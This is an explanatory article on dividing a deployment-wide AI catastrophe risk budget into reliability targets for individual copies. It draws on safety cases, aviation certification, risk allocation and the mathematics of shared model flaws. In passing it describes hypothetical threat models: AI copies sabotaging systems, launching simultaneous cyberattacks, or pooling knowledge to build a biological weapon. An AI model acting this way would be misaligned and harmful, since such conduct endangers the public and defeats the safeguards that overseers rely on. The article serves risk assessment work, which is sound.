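# From a deployment-wide risk budget to reliability targets for each AI copy

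## What is a risk budget for an AI deployment, and who sets one?

A risk budget is the largest total probability of a stated harm that someone accepts for an activity over a stated period. Risk managers also use the terms risk threshold, risk limit and risk tolerance. Regulators of nuclear plants, airliners and rocket launches have long worked with such limits. The idea is newer in artificial intelligence, where a developer trains one model and then runs many copies of it at once. Engineers therefore have to turn a limit on the whole deployment into a standard they can check on a single copy.

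### Terms

The AI models behind today's chatbots and software agents are large sets of numbers, called weights, that the developer sets during training. One fixed set of weights is a *model version*. A *copy* is one running instance of a model version. Copies of the same version share its weights, but each has its own context and tasks. The *deployment* is all the copies a developer runs over a stated period, together with the software and people around them.

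*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), which tries to apply the methods of safety engineering to advanced AI, uses the term "AI macrosystem" for nearly the same thing. Its example includes OpenAI's millions of running instances of GPT-4, the contractors who review flagged outputs, and the procedures for changing the scope of the deployment. The people and procedures belong in the definition because they affect the outcome. A reviewer who stops a dangerous output in time prevents one copy's failure from becoming a failure of the whole deployment.

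*Exposure* is the number of occasions for failure, counted in tasks, requests, hours or copy-years (one copy running for one year). A *reliability target* is the largest failure probability that a developer allows for one unit, such as a copy or a task. The risk budget covers the whole deployment, so deriving a target from it depends heavily on how the units' failures are related.

Failures are *independent* when one copy's failure doesn't change the probability that another fails. They are *correlated* when they occur together more often than they would if they were independent. Copies of one model version can fail together because they share any flaw in the weights. If an oddly worded document leads one copy to ignore its instructions, the same document will probably have that effect on many others. Engineers call such a shared condition a *common cause*.

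A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Clymer and colleagues report that six British industries use them. In the version they propose for AI, the developer breaks the deployment into smaller systems, then uses arguments about each one to build the argument for the whole. The developer must show that the probability of a catastrophe during the period under review, called the "deployment window", is below an acceptable threshold. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example.

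### A running example

Suppose a developer runs 100,000 copies of one model version, each copy carries out 1,000 tasks a year, and the budget for a catastrophe is a 0.1% chance per year. The 0.1% comes from Clymer and colleagues, who apply it to a deployment window of unspecified length. The one-year period and the numbers of copies and tasks are hypothetical. This deployment has an exposure of 100,000 copy-years, or 100 million tasks, per year.

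If a thousand developers each ran a deployment that used up a risk budget of exactly 0.1% per year, they would cause one catastrophe a year on average. Whether that budget is strict depends on how many developers run such deployments and for how long. One developer that uses its full budget every year for ten years runs a risk of about 1% over the decade. Ten such developers run a combined risk of about 9.5% over the decade, if the risks are independent across developers and years.

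### Fixing the budget

Setting a risk budget starts with naming the harm and its severity, because a percentage is meaningless without them. Clymer and colleagues define a catastrophe as large-scale devastation of a specified severity, and suggest billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths as possible cut-offs. They say an AI deployment causes a catastrophe if the catastrophe happens and would have been unlikely without the direct involvement of the deployment's AI systems. This definition covers people misusing the systems, systems acting on their own, and mixtures of the two.

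*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) is the most detailed guide to the remaining choices, and reviews practice in aviation, nuclear power, shipping and several other industries. ("Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose systems of the day.) The researchers point out that a limit should be stricter when it covers fewer of the ways harm could occur, because each accounts for only a fraction of the total risk. For example, American rocket launch rules once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of explosive debris, toxic release and blast overpressure. A later rule replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which is nearly the same total. A developer that allows 0.1% for biological attacks and another 0.1% for cyberattacks may not notice that it has accepted a total of up to 0.2%.

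Likewise, a shorter period contains less of the risk, so it calls for a smaller number. Koessler and colleagues think twelve months might suit AI companies because it fits the business year. But they note that developing a biological weapon may take several years, so harm that began with a model's help in one year might not be counted in that year. They also suspect that a limit for AI may need to cover the whole world, since the companies sell their services globally.

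A risk budget also needs a baseline. For harms that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the increase in risk that the AI system causes. They want that increase measured in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. But the choice of baseline is contested. A company could compare its model with a world without AI or with a world that already contains its competitors' models, and the second comparison makes almost any release look harmless. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers use different baselines, and warns that total risk can rise unnoticed while each release seems to add little.

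Once the harm and the period are settled, somebody has to choose the acceptable probability. The usual principle is to accept a lower probability for a worse harm. The International Civil Aviation Organization applies this with a grid of five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, and five levels of likelihood, from extremely improbable to frequent. A likelihood that would be tolerable for a minor nuisance is unacceptable for an event that would destroy an aircraft. Clymer and colleagues recommend a similar grid for AI, on which severity might run from "10 - 100 lives lost" up to the total disempowerment of humanity. A 0.1% limit would be only one of several entries on such a grid.

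Some regulators set their risk limits by looking at the risks people already accept in ordinary life, such as driving. A few, notably in shipping, weigh costs against benefits. Most, as far as Koessler and colleagues can tell, have copied another industry or country. The limits are fairly similar for the risk to a single person, where one in a million per year is common, but they differ widely for large accidents. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year.

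The 0.1% in the running example is lax compared with those figures. Under British limits for transporting dangerous substances, a yearly probability of one in 10,000 is unacceptable for 1,000 deaths, and 0.1% is ten times that. The comparison is rough, because the British limits cover one kind of transport rather than a technology used all over the world, and regulators may allow more risk where they expect larger benefits. Still, 0.1% is best read as a convenient figure for arithmetic, since nobody has shown that it is the right one.

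### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk budget is a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be, which Koessler and colleagues call a *risk threshold*. One of their examples is a rule that the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to do a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. AI companies more often use a *capability threshold*, which specifies something a model can do and the safety measures required once it can. For instance, once a model can give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon, the developer must add filters, restrict access or guard the weights more closely.

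Capability is an imperfect proxy for risk. The harm that follows from a dangerous ability also depends on how many malicious people have access to the model, how competent and willing they are, and how well society has prepared. It depends on the size of the deployment too. A model gets the same score on a biology test whether its developer runs 100 copies or 100,000, so a threshold based only on that score doesn't reflect exposure. A risk threshold does, because the probability of harm over a year depends on how much the copies do in that year.

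Even so, Koessler and colleagues recommend that, for now, companies base day-to-day decisions mainly on capability thresholds and use risk thresholds to help set those capability thresholds. Under their approach, a company first defines the risk it will accept. It then builds risk models, which trace the paths from an AI model's abilities to actual harm, and uses them to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold. The risk threshold may also inform a release decision directly, but as one consideration among others.

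Their reason is that nobody can yet estimate the risk well. There are few past incidents to learn from, the worst outcomes are rare by nature, and some may be of a kind no one has thought of. Knowledge is also divided, since companies know what their models can do while governments know more about the people who might abuse them. And a strict rule would tempt companies to produce low estimates. A limit can still be useful even if crossing it doesn't automatically block deployment. Crossing it might oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests, possibly with outside evaluators.

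There are also good arguments for risk thresholds, most of which Koessler and colleagues make themselves. A limit fixed in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. Measuring risks in a common unit also lets a company compare cyber risks with biological ones and direct its safety effort where it reduces risk most. Capability thresholds set without an underlying risk threshold may permit very different amounts of risk in different areas without anyone knowing.

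### What developers and lawmakers state today

In practice, capability thresholds are the most common way of deciding what risk is acceptable in frontier AI, according to a February 2026 review by Ziosi and colleagues. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the independent model evaluator METR, lists such thresholds in nine companies' policies, including those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. Two of the nine, xAI and Magic, rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks. But a benchmark score measures how well a model performs a task, not the probability that a deployment ends in catastrophe.

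Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is one company that has published its approach. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's first policy, in 2023, set out the measures it thought necessary to keep catastrophic risk at an "acceptable level" and committed it to pause if it could not put them in place in time. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, judged the indicators in a later version to be mostly qualitative and not directly measurable.

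Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The version that took effect in July (Anthropic, 2026) aims to keep catastrophic risks "reliably low" across the industry. Under it, a developer should make "a strong argument" for safety for each capability threshold. For AI systems with wide access to sensitive assets, for example, the argument must be that they will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. That standard does not include a probability. The threshold for automated research does include numbers, but they measure ability and speed. It is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at no more than five times the cost, or if AI research doubles the pace of AI progress.

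The rewrite also affects who should hold the budget. Under the earlier policy, Anthropic promised to reduce the absolute risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now argues that the combined risk from all developers is what matters to society, and that if a careful company stops alone, careless ones may be left to develop AI without it. It would prefer third parties to judge every developer's safety arguments. Even if one finds this reasoning self-serving, risk does add up across deployments. Ten deployments with a budget of 0.1% a year each have a combined risk of roughly 1% a year.

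The company states its assessments of actual risk in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, says for example that the expected harm from known misalignment (AI behaviour that a well-informed person would find clearly objectionable) is "low", and that one severe hidden form of misalignment is "very unlikely". The underlying quantity is the total catastrophic harm expected from misaligned computations after safeguards are applied. The LessWrong post *making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains how the report splits this total by type of misalignment, and then into factors for how likely each type is, how much harm it would do and how much of that harm would get past the safeguards. The grades for these factors run from "high" to "very low", and one factor has no grade. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts the decomposition as true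 by definition but does not see how anyone could sum the harms or use the result.

According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic raised its overall grade for misalignment in the same report from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents. An outsider can't tell from the change in wording alone whether the estimate doubled or grew a hundredfold. Anthropic kept the grade at "low" for its later models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Outside review has used the same vocabulary. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models in use in mid-July were "low", but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

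Release decisions can also rest on judgement. When Anthropic delayed its newest model by six weeks in November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could last longer "if we are not satisfied" with progress on safety and security by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

European rules allow developers to express risk in numbers but don't require it. Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which Ziosi and colleagues describe, a developer must estimate its risks and compare them with thresholds, leaving a safety margin for problems such as weak testing or safeguards that fail. It may give the estimate as a score such as "moderate", as a pairing such as "unlikely" with "high" impact, or as a range of percentages set against a range of damage in euros. The example of the last format leaves the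 figures blank for the developer to fill in. The EU's AI Act, in the passages that Koessler and colleagues quote, requires measures proportionate to the severity and probability of the risks. It sets one numerical threshold, 10<sup>25</sup> operations of training computation, above which a model counts as posing systemic risk, but this measures size rather than risk.

American law does more to define catastrophic risk than to limit it. In a legislative proposal of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) recommends defining catastrophic risk in line with California's SB 53, as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's activity will contribute to significant death, injury or damage. This definition gives no probability, and lawyers can dispute what counts as foreseeable and material.

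None of the standards just described sets a probability of catastrophe for a whole deployment. They rely instead on a capability level, a demand for a strong argument, or a word on a scale, and developers mostly apply these to themselves. In aviation, Ziosi and colleagues note, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable rate of catastrophic accidents, not the manufacturers. Koessler and colleagues likewise regard regulators as the most legitimate body to set the limit for AI, but urge companies to start experimenting with their own limits.

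### The objection from false precision

The developers may be right to avoid numbers. Ziosi and colleagues caution that a quantitative score can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, especially when people use it to compare very different risks or to allocate resources. If nobody knows the chance of an AI catastrophe to within a factor of a hundred, an estimate of "0.1%" on a form will look more precise than it is. The number may also protect a company that chose its answer first. Koessler and colleagues warn that because the estimates are subjective, a company can reach the result it wants with "an added veneer of plausibility".

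They reply that a company that deploys a system accepts some level of risk whether or not it writes the level down. For example, it might be accepting a 0.01% increase in the chance that a malicious actor obtains a biological weapon. Leaving the figure unstated does not change the risk, and it makes it harder for anyone outside the company to object.

This seems right about the budget but less helpful about the estimate. A budget is a decision, so it can be exact even when the risk is hard to measure, just as a speed limit can be exact even where the police have poor instruments. The objection still applies to the estimate, which is a measurement. Suppose the developer in the running example concludes that its yearly risk is between 0.01% and 1%. The budget of 0.1% falls inside that range, so the developer can't tell whether it meets the budget, and it would mislead people by reporting the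 middle of the range as its result. It can report the whole range and say that it has not shown the budget is met. Koessler and colleagues have roughly this role in mind for a risk threshold while the estimates remain poor.

Describing risk in words does not avoid the problem either. Two reviewers can agree that a risk is "low" without realizing that one of them means one in a hundred and the other means one in a million. An engineer also needs a number, such as 0.1% a year, to begin working out how much risk each of 100,000 copies may contribute.

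## How is a budget divided among copies that fail independently?

The running example has a budget of 0.1% a year for 100,000 copies. The target for each copy depends on how the copies' risks combine, which is simplest to calculate when the copies fail independently. Here, a copy "fails" when it causes the catastrophe without help from other copies.

### The chance of at least one failure

Suppose every copy has the same probability *p* of failing during the year. It then gets through the year safely with probability 1 − *p*. The probabilities of independent events multiply, so two copies both get through with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup>, and all *N* copies get through with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. In every other case at least one copy fails. The probability of at least one failure is therefore

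1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>

If each of 100,000 copies has a one-in-a-million chance of failing each year, the chance of at least one failure is 9.5%, which is 95 times the budget. The formula is the natural starting point. Clymer and colleagues also give it, but they call it naive, partly because a developer that catches one copy attempting something dangerous will probably tighten its control over the rest.

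To find the target, set the formula equal to the budget *B* and solve for *p*:

*p* = 1 − (1 − *B*)<sup>1/*N*</sup>

With *B* = 0.001 and *N* = 100,000, this gives 1.0005 × 10<sup>−8</sup>, or about one in 100 million per copy-year. Dividing the budget by the number of copies, *B*/*N*, gives 1 × 10<sup>−8</sup>. The two answers differ by 0.05%, far less than the uncertainty in any estimate of the risk.

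The exact target and *B*/*N* are so close because two copies rarely fail in the same year. Adding up the copies' separate probabilities double-counts the years in which two copies fail, so the sum slightly overstates the chance that anything goes wrong. In the running example, the chance of two or more failures in the same year is only about one in two million. The gap widens as the budget grows, with the exact target about 5% looser than *B*/*N* for a budget of 10% and 39% looser for a budget of 50%. Nobody would accept a budget that large for a catastrophe, so *B*/*N* is good enough in practice.

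The budget can also be divided by the deployment's 100 million tasks a year, which gives a target of one failure in 100 billion tasks.

### The union bound

The simpler rule also keeps the total risk within budget even if the copies don't fail independently. This follows from the union bound, also called Boole's inequality.

Let *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub>, …, *p*<sub>*N*</sub> be the copies' failure probabilities, and let *K* be the number of copies that fail during the year. Define a second quantity, *A*, which is 1 if any copy fails and 0 if none does. However the year turns out, *A* is never larger than *K*: both are 0 if no copy fails, and otherwise *A* is 1 and *K* is at least 1. So the average of *A* over all possible outcomes can't be larger than the average of *K*. The average of *A* is just the probability of at least one failure. The average of *K* is the sum of the separate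 probabilities, because averages add whether or not the underlying events are related. Hence

P(at least one failure) ≤ *p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + *p*<sub>*N*</sub>

If no copy's probability exceeds *B*/*N*, the sum can't exceed *B*. The proof makes no assumption about how the failures are related.

The total risk depends on how the copies' failures are related. Suppose each of 100,000 copies has a one in 100 million chance of failing in a year. If no two copies ever fail in the same year, the total risk is exactly 0.1%, which is the worst case. If the copies fail independently, the total is 0.09995%, which is almost as high. If they always fail together, it is one in 100 million, the same as for a single copy.

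A developer that meets the *B*/*N* target therefore doesn't have to prove that its copies fail independently. Independence matters for showing that a looser target would exceed the budget. If the copies with a one-in-a-million chance of failure fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is 9.5%. If they always fail together, it is one in a million, well within the budget. A regulator who rejects one in a million as too lax for this deployment is assuming something about how failures are related, and should state that assumption.

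The guarantee holds only if each copy's probability includes every way it could fail, including through flaws it shares with other copies. Counting only the accidents peculiar to one copy makes the sum too low. The sum also leaves out catastrophes that require several copies, which Clymer and colleagues assess separately. Their examples are AI systems that all launch cyberattacks at once, before the developer has time to respond, and systems that pool their knowledge to develop a biological weapon that none could develop alone. A developer could reserve part of the budget for such cases. If it reserves half, it has 0.05% left to divide, and the target for each copy tightens to one in 200 million.

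### What happens as the deployment grows

Each copy's target depends on both the budget and the number of copies. With ten times as many copies, the target has to be ten times stricter. If the developer keeps the old target, the total risk rises.

| Copies | Target per copy-year for a 0.1% budget | Total yearly risk if every copy stays at one in 100 million and failures are independent |
|---|---|---|
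| 100,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 1 in 1 billion | 1% |
| 10 million | 1 in 10 billion | 9.5% |
| 100 million | 1 in 100 billion | 63% |

A safety argument can stop working when a developer deploys more copies, even if the model stays the same. A developer running a trial of 1,000 copies can meet the 0.1% budget if each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of failing. If the trial goes well and the developer expands to 100,000 copies, the same model with the same safeguards may carry a risk of 9.5%. The trial's success is little evidence about this larger risk, since a trial with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe will nearly always go well.

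### Choosing what to divide by

The number of copies is often a poor measure of exposure. A developer can start a copy to answer one question and shut it down seconds later, or leave it running for months. Suppose ten copies run side by side all year. If the developer's software replaces each of them every hour, it will start 87,600 copies to do the same work. An engineer who divided the budget by the number of copies started would needlessly make the target 8,760 times stricter.

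Copy-years fix this problem, but they don't account for how busy each copy is. Suppose one copy carries out 10,000 tasks a year and another carries out ten. A target of one in 100 billion per task allows the busier copy a yearly risk of one in 10 million and the other a risk of one in 10 billion, which seems to better reflect their chances to do harm. Counting tasks also makes growth easier to see. If customers start giving every copy twice as much work, the number of tasks rises from 100 million to 200 million, while copy-years stay at 100,000. A developer that tracks tasks will notice that it has to halve its per-task target.

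Hours may be a better unit for copies that run continuously, such as those monitoring a computer network. The running example has 876 million copy-hours a year, so the target is one failure per 876 billion copy-hours.

The best divisor is generally the quantity that risk is most nearly proportional to. Tasks are a good choice if they are roughly alike, but less so if one is to write a birthday poem and the next is to update a hospital's software. Equal shares then make little sense, and the developer needs to sort the tasks by how dangerous they are.

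### Aviation's one in a billion

Aircraft engineers have used this kind of division for decades. Their best-known figure is one in a billion, or 10<sup>−9</sup>, per flight hour. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on showing that aircraft systems are safe enough, explains where the figure came from.

In the 1960s, Britain's civil aviation authority was setting standards for Concorde. It took the probability of a severe accident to be about one per million flight hours, and roughly estimated that 10% of these accidents came from hazards in the aircraft's systems. On that basis, it reasoned that systems should cause fewer than one severe accident per 10 million flight hours. This limit of 10<sup>−7</sup> covered all of the aircraft's catastrophic "failure conditions" together. (A failure condition is a dangerous state of the aircraft that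 one or more faults can bring about.)

Applying the limit turned out to be hard. Engineers would have had to analyse every hazard and show that the probabilities added up to less than 10<sup>−7</sup>, which the authority came to see as onerous and somewhat impractical. So it assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit:

10<sup>−6</sup> × 10% = 10<sup>−7</sup> for all systems

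10<sup>−7</sup> ÷ 100 = 10<sup>−9</sup> for each failure condition

The last step applies the *B*/*N* rule to failure conditions instead of copies. An engineer can check each condition separately, because the union bound keeps the total risk within the budget if every condition meets its target. The FAA adopted this approach in 1982 and still uses the same numbers, except for single failures that could cause a catastrophe by themselves. A design should rule those out however unlikely they are.

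The weak point is that the authority assumed the figure of 100. An aircraft with 200 catastrophic failure conditions, each just meeting the standard, could have twice the intended risk. The FAA justifies the numbers by experience, since using them with fail-safe design and qualitative guidance has produced aircraft systems whose safety record it considers acceptable. It also warns that meeting 10<sup>−9</sup> by calculation is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur.

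The British authority divided risk among causes within one aircraft, not among aircraft, so the one-in-a-billion figure does not limit the total risk across many AI copies. Suppose airlines fly 50 million hours a year and each hour carries a 10<sup>−7</sup> risk of an accident caused by systems. They would average five such accidents a year, and ten if they doubled their flying, even though every aircraft still met the standard. The FAA says its figures are criteria for judging a design, not goals or expectations for the accident rate.

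A budget for an AI deployment covers the whole fleet, which is one reason its targets are so strict. The aviation figure closest to a target for one copy is 10<sup>−7</sup> per hour, because it covers all the systems on one aircraft. The running example's target of one in 876 billion per copy-hour is almost 90,000 times stricter. The harm that the AI budget covers is also much greater.

AI developers could still use the British method for a second division, splitting each copy's target of one in 100 million per year among the ways a copy can fail. If there were 100 ways, each would get a target of one in 10 billion per year. But this requires a reasonably complete list of the ways a copy can fail. Developers would be prudent to reserve part of the target for causes missing from the list, although no one can say how large that part should be.

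### Unequal shares

The union bound only requires that the shares add up to no more than the budget, so they don't have to be equal. Control engineers, who design the software that steers vehicles and other machines, have studied how best to divide such a budget. In their terms, a *chance constraint* is a limit on the probability that a plan goes wrong, and a *risk allocation* is the division of that probability among the parts of the plan. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) still uses the union bound to replace one overall limit with many separate ones.

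*Market-based Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems* (Ono and Williams, 2009) explains the idea with a racing driver who wants to finish as fast as possible with at most a 0.1% chance of hitting a wall. A good driver keeps to the middle of the track on the straight and takes most of the allowed risk at the corner, cutting close to the wall, because the same amount of risk saves more time there.

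In an example of this, two drones fight a forest fire, and the mission fails if either is lost. One, the tanker, drops water, and the other, the observer, watches the fire. Flying low is more dangerous but helps both do their jobs better, especially the tanker. In the best plan, the tanker flies low and uses most of the allowed risk, while the observer stays high.

Ono and Williams find the shares by treating risk as something the drones buy. A central program sets a price, and each drone calculates how much risk to buy at that price. The program raises the price if the total demand exceeds the budget and lowers it if the total falls short. When demand matches the budget, a little extra risk would benefit both drones equally, so moving some from one to the other would not improve the plan.

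Equal shares tend to waste part of the budget, because some parts of a plan have little use for theirs. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) criticises earlier methods for fixing equal shares, which makes plans more cautious than the risk limit requires. The algorithm in *Iterative Risk Allocation* (Ono and Williams, 2008) starts with equal shares and works out a plan. It then moves some of the unused risk from constraints that aren't holding the plan back to those that are, and repeats. *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020) compares the two approaches on a problem with a 3% risk limit. The true probability of failure was far below 3% with equal shares and very close to it with iterative allocation.

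Keeping risk far below the limit can require much more control effort. Ono and Williams ran their algorithm on 237 randomly generated problems with a 5% limit on the probability of failure. Its plans had a failure probability of 3.8% on average. An older, much more conservative method, which used a different approximation rather than equal shares, kept the probability below 0.001%, but its plans took nearly four times as much control effort.

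### An example with two classes of copy

Suppose that 1,000 of the 100,000 copies can change the software on important servers, and the other 99,000 can only chat with customers. The developer estimates that each copy with server access currently has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and that each chat copy has a one-in-a-billion chance. (All these numbers are hypothetical.) Together, the copies with server access have about a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and the chat copies about 0.01%, so the deployment's total risk is about ten times its budget of 0.1%.

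The developer could give every copy the same target, or it could give 90% of the budget to the copies with server access.

| | Chat copies | Copies with server access |
|---|---|---|
| Number of copies | 99,000 | 1,000 |
| Current risk per copy-year | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100,000 |
| **Equal shares:** target | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 million |
| Reduction in risk needed | None | 1,000-fold |
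| **Unequal shares:** part of the budget | 0.01% | 0.09% |
| Target | 1 in 990 million | 1 in 1.1 million |
| Reduction in risk needed | None | 11-fold |

Both divisions keep the total risk within 0.1%. With equal shares, the developer has to make the copies with server access 1,000 times safer, while most of the chat copies' share goes unused. With unequal shares, making the copies with server access 11 times safer is enough. Those copies get most of the budget and also most of the engineering effort, since the chat copies already meet their target.

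Some of that effort can go into the software around the model. *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) suggests separating a self-driving car's most complex functions from simpler safety functions, so that engineers can apply existing software safety methods. Similarly, a developer might put a small, simple program between the copies and the servers and hold that program to the strictest standard.

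Control engineers regard unused risk as waste because they want the best performance the limit allows, but when the risk is of a catastrophe, leaving some of it unused makes people safer. If the developer in the example met the equal target, its total risk would be about 0.011%, roughly a ninth of what the budget permits. If a 1,000-fold reduction is practical, the developer should probably make it. Unequal shares are more useful when such a reduction is impractical, or when a uniform standard would lead the developer to spend its effort proving that harmless copies are safe.

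Unequal shares also require the developer to track each class separately. Once the copies with server access are at their target, adding another 1,000 of them would raise the total risk to about 0.19%, while adding 1,000 chat copies would raise it by only 0.0001 percentage points. The developer also has to put each copy in the right class. The chat copies are safe mainly because they can't do much. If 1% of them gained access to the servers without the extra safeguards, and so had a one-in-100,000 chance of failure each, those 990 copies alone would add a risk of about 1%, ten times the whole budget.

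The larger difficulty is estimating the risk for each class. Ono and Williams can calculate their probabilities because they assume that disturbances, such as gusts of wind, follow a bell curve of known width. Nobody has a comparable model of how an AI copy comes to cause a catastrophe.

*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026), a mathematical framework for monitoring a deployed AI system, divides the system's risk among its datasets, hardware and models, and sets a limit for each of these three components. The probability that any component exceeds its limit, at any of *T* future time steps, must be at most *δ*. It is enough for the probabilities allotted to each component at each step to add up to no more than *δ*. The simplest choice is an equal share, *δ*/(3*T*). Banerjee and Raju call this easy to implement but say that it "need not be efficient", and they recommend tailoring the shares to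 components and time steps where better information is available.

The result also requires the monitoring system to subtract a margin from each share to allow for error in its probability estimates. With *δ* at 0.1% and daily steps for a year, there are 1,095 shares of slightly less than one in a million each. If the estimates could be too low by more than that, the margin would use up the entire share, and the guarantee would fail even for a component with an estimated risk of zero.

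## What changes when copies share a cause of failure?

The *B*/*N* rule keeps a deployment within its budget no matter how its copies' failures are related. An engineer has to know what the copies have in common to work out whether a looser target would also be enough, or how many copies would fail in a bad year. Copies of one model version share their weights, among other things. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a fault in a widely used model can spread to all the applications that depend on it, in several sectors at once.

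### One flaw in every copy

In the simplest model of a shared cause, training produces a flawed model version with probability *q* and a sound one otherwise. If the version is sound, no copy fails. If it is flawed, each copy fails during the year with probability *r*, independently of the others. Every copy has the flaw, but only some meet a task that triggers it.

A particular copy fails only if the version is flawed and the copy then triggers the flaw, so its overall failure probability is *qr*. With *N* copies, the chance that at least one fails is

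*q* × [1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*N*</sup>]

The part in brackets is the formula for independent copies, which now applies only when the version is flawed. The average number of failures is *Nqr*.

Suppose *q* is 0.1%, *r* is 1% and there are 100,000 copies. Each copy's overall failure probability is 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. If the copies failed independently, the chance of at least one failure would be 63%. With the shared flaw it is about 0.1%, because copies fail only if the version is flawed, and then at least one failure is almost certain. If the version is flawed, about 1,000 copies fail.

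The expected number of failures is one in both cases, so a developer that tracked only the average would see no difference. Independent copies usually have no more than two failures in a year, while copies with a shared flaw have a 0.1% chance of about 1,000 failures and otherwise have none.

In the deployment with independent copies, one copy's failure leaves every other copy's probability of failure at one in 100,000. In the deployment where copies could share a flaw, one failure proves that the version is flawed, which raises every other copy's probability of failure to 1%.

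The next table shows what happens as the deployment grows. Each copy has the same one-in-100,000 failure probability throughout.

| Copies | Chance of at least one failure, independent copies | Chance of at least one failure, shared flaw | Average number of failures if the version is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.001% | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.06% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.1% | 10 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 0.1% | 1,000 |
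| 1 million | 99.995% | 0.1% | 10,000 |

When copies share a flaw, the chance of at least one failure levels off at *q*. Past about 1,000 copies, adding more hardly changes that chance but increases the number of copies that fail together.

For a harm that one copy can cause alone, the developer should therefore focus on reducing *q*. Halving *q* would halve the risk, whereas cutting *r* from 1% to 0.1% would barely help, since about 100 of the 100,000 copies would still fail if the version were flawed. The deployment in this example just meets its 0.1% budget, even though each copy's failure probability is 1,000 times the *B*/*N* target of one in 100 million.

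That result assumes that sound versions never fail, which is unrealistic. If each copy of a sound version had an independent one-in-100-million chance of failing, those failures would add another 0.1%, bringing the total to twice the budget. The developer would have to divide the budget between the two sources, perhaps allowing 0.05% for a flaw in the version and 0.05% for everything else.

This two-step structure covers more cases than it seems to, because of a theorem about *exchangeable* events. Yes-or-no events are exchangeable if swapping them around leaves the probability of every pattern unchanged. Copies of one version that do similar work are roughly exchangeable, because there is no reason to think copy 17 is more likely to fail than copy 70,000. In 1931 Bruno de Finetti proved that any infinite sequence of exchangeable events is a mixture of independent sequences. *Computable de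 Finetti measures* (2009) describes this as equivalent to choosing a coin's weight at random and then flipping the coin repeatedly. For AI copies, the coin's weight is the failure probability that training happened to give the version. The shared-flaw model allows only two weights, zero and 1%, and a more realistic model would allow many. The theorem can fail for a finite group, but *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) explains that the mixture becomes a better approximation the further the sequence could be extended, and a developer can usually start more copies.

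### Does a 5% risk grow with more copies?

The LessWrong post *the role of epistemic vs aleatory uncertainty in quantifying* considers a version of this problem in which an imaginary system, SketchyBot, has a 5% chance of destroying the world if one copy runs for a month. Its author had previously claimed that running it for five years would raise the chance to about 95% (1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup>), and that running many copies side by side would have a similar effect.

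The post retracts this. The calculation treats each month's risk as independent, but the 5% may instead reflect uncertainty about what kind of system SketchyBot is. Perhaps there is a 95% chance that it is completely safe and a 5% chance that it destroys the world on its first day. In that case the risk stays at 5% however long it runs. A commenter made the same point about a system whose values are already either completely aligned with what people want or not when someone first turns it on. Running more copies also leaves the risk at 5%.

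This is the shared-flaw model with *q* at 5% and *r* close to one. Software engineers have a more careful form of the argument. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, apply it to aircraft. Let *p* be the probability that a program has no dangerous faults, and let *f* be the probability that a faulty program fails on any one flight. The chance of getting through *n* flights without a failure is

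*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

The first term doesn't shrink as *n* grows. If engineers are 99% confident that the program is free of faults, they can expect at least a 99% chance of no failures over the life of the whole fleet, even over hundreds of millions of flights. Rushby and colleagues think this explains how aircraft software certification works in practice. They add that certifiers and the public will want some assurance for the case where the software has faults.

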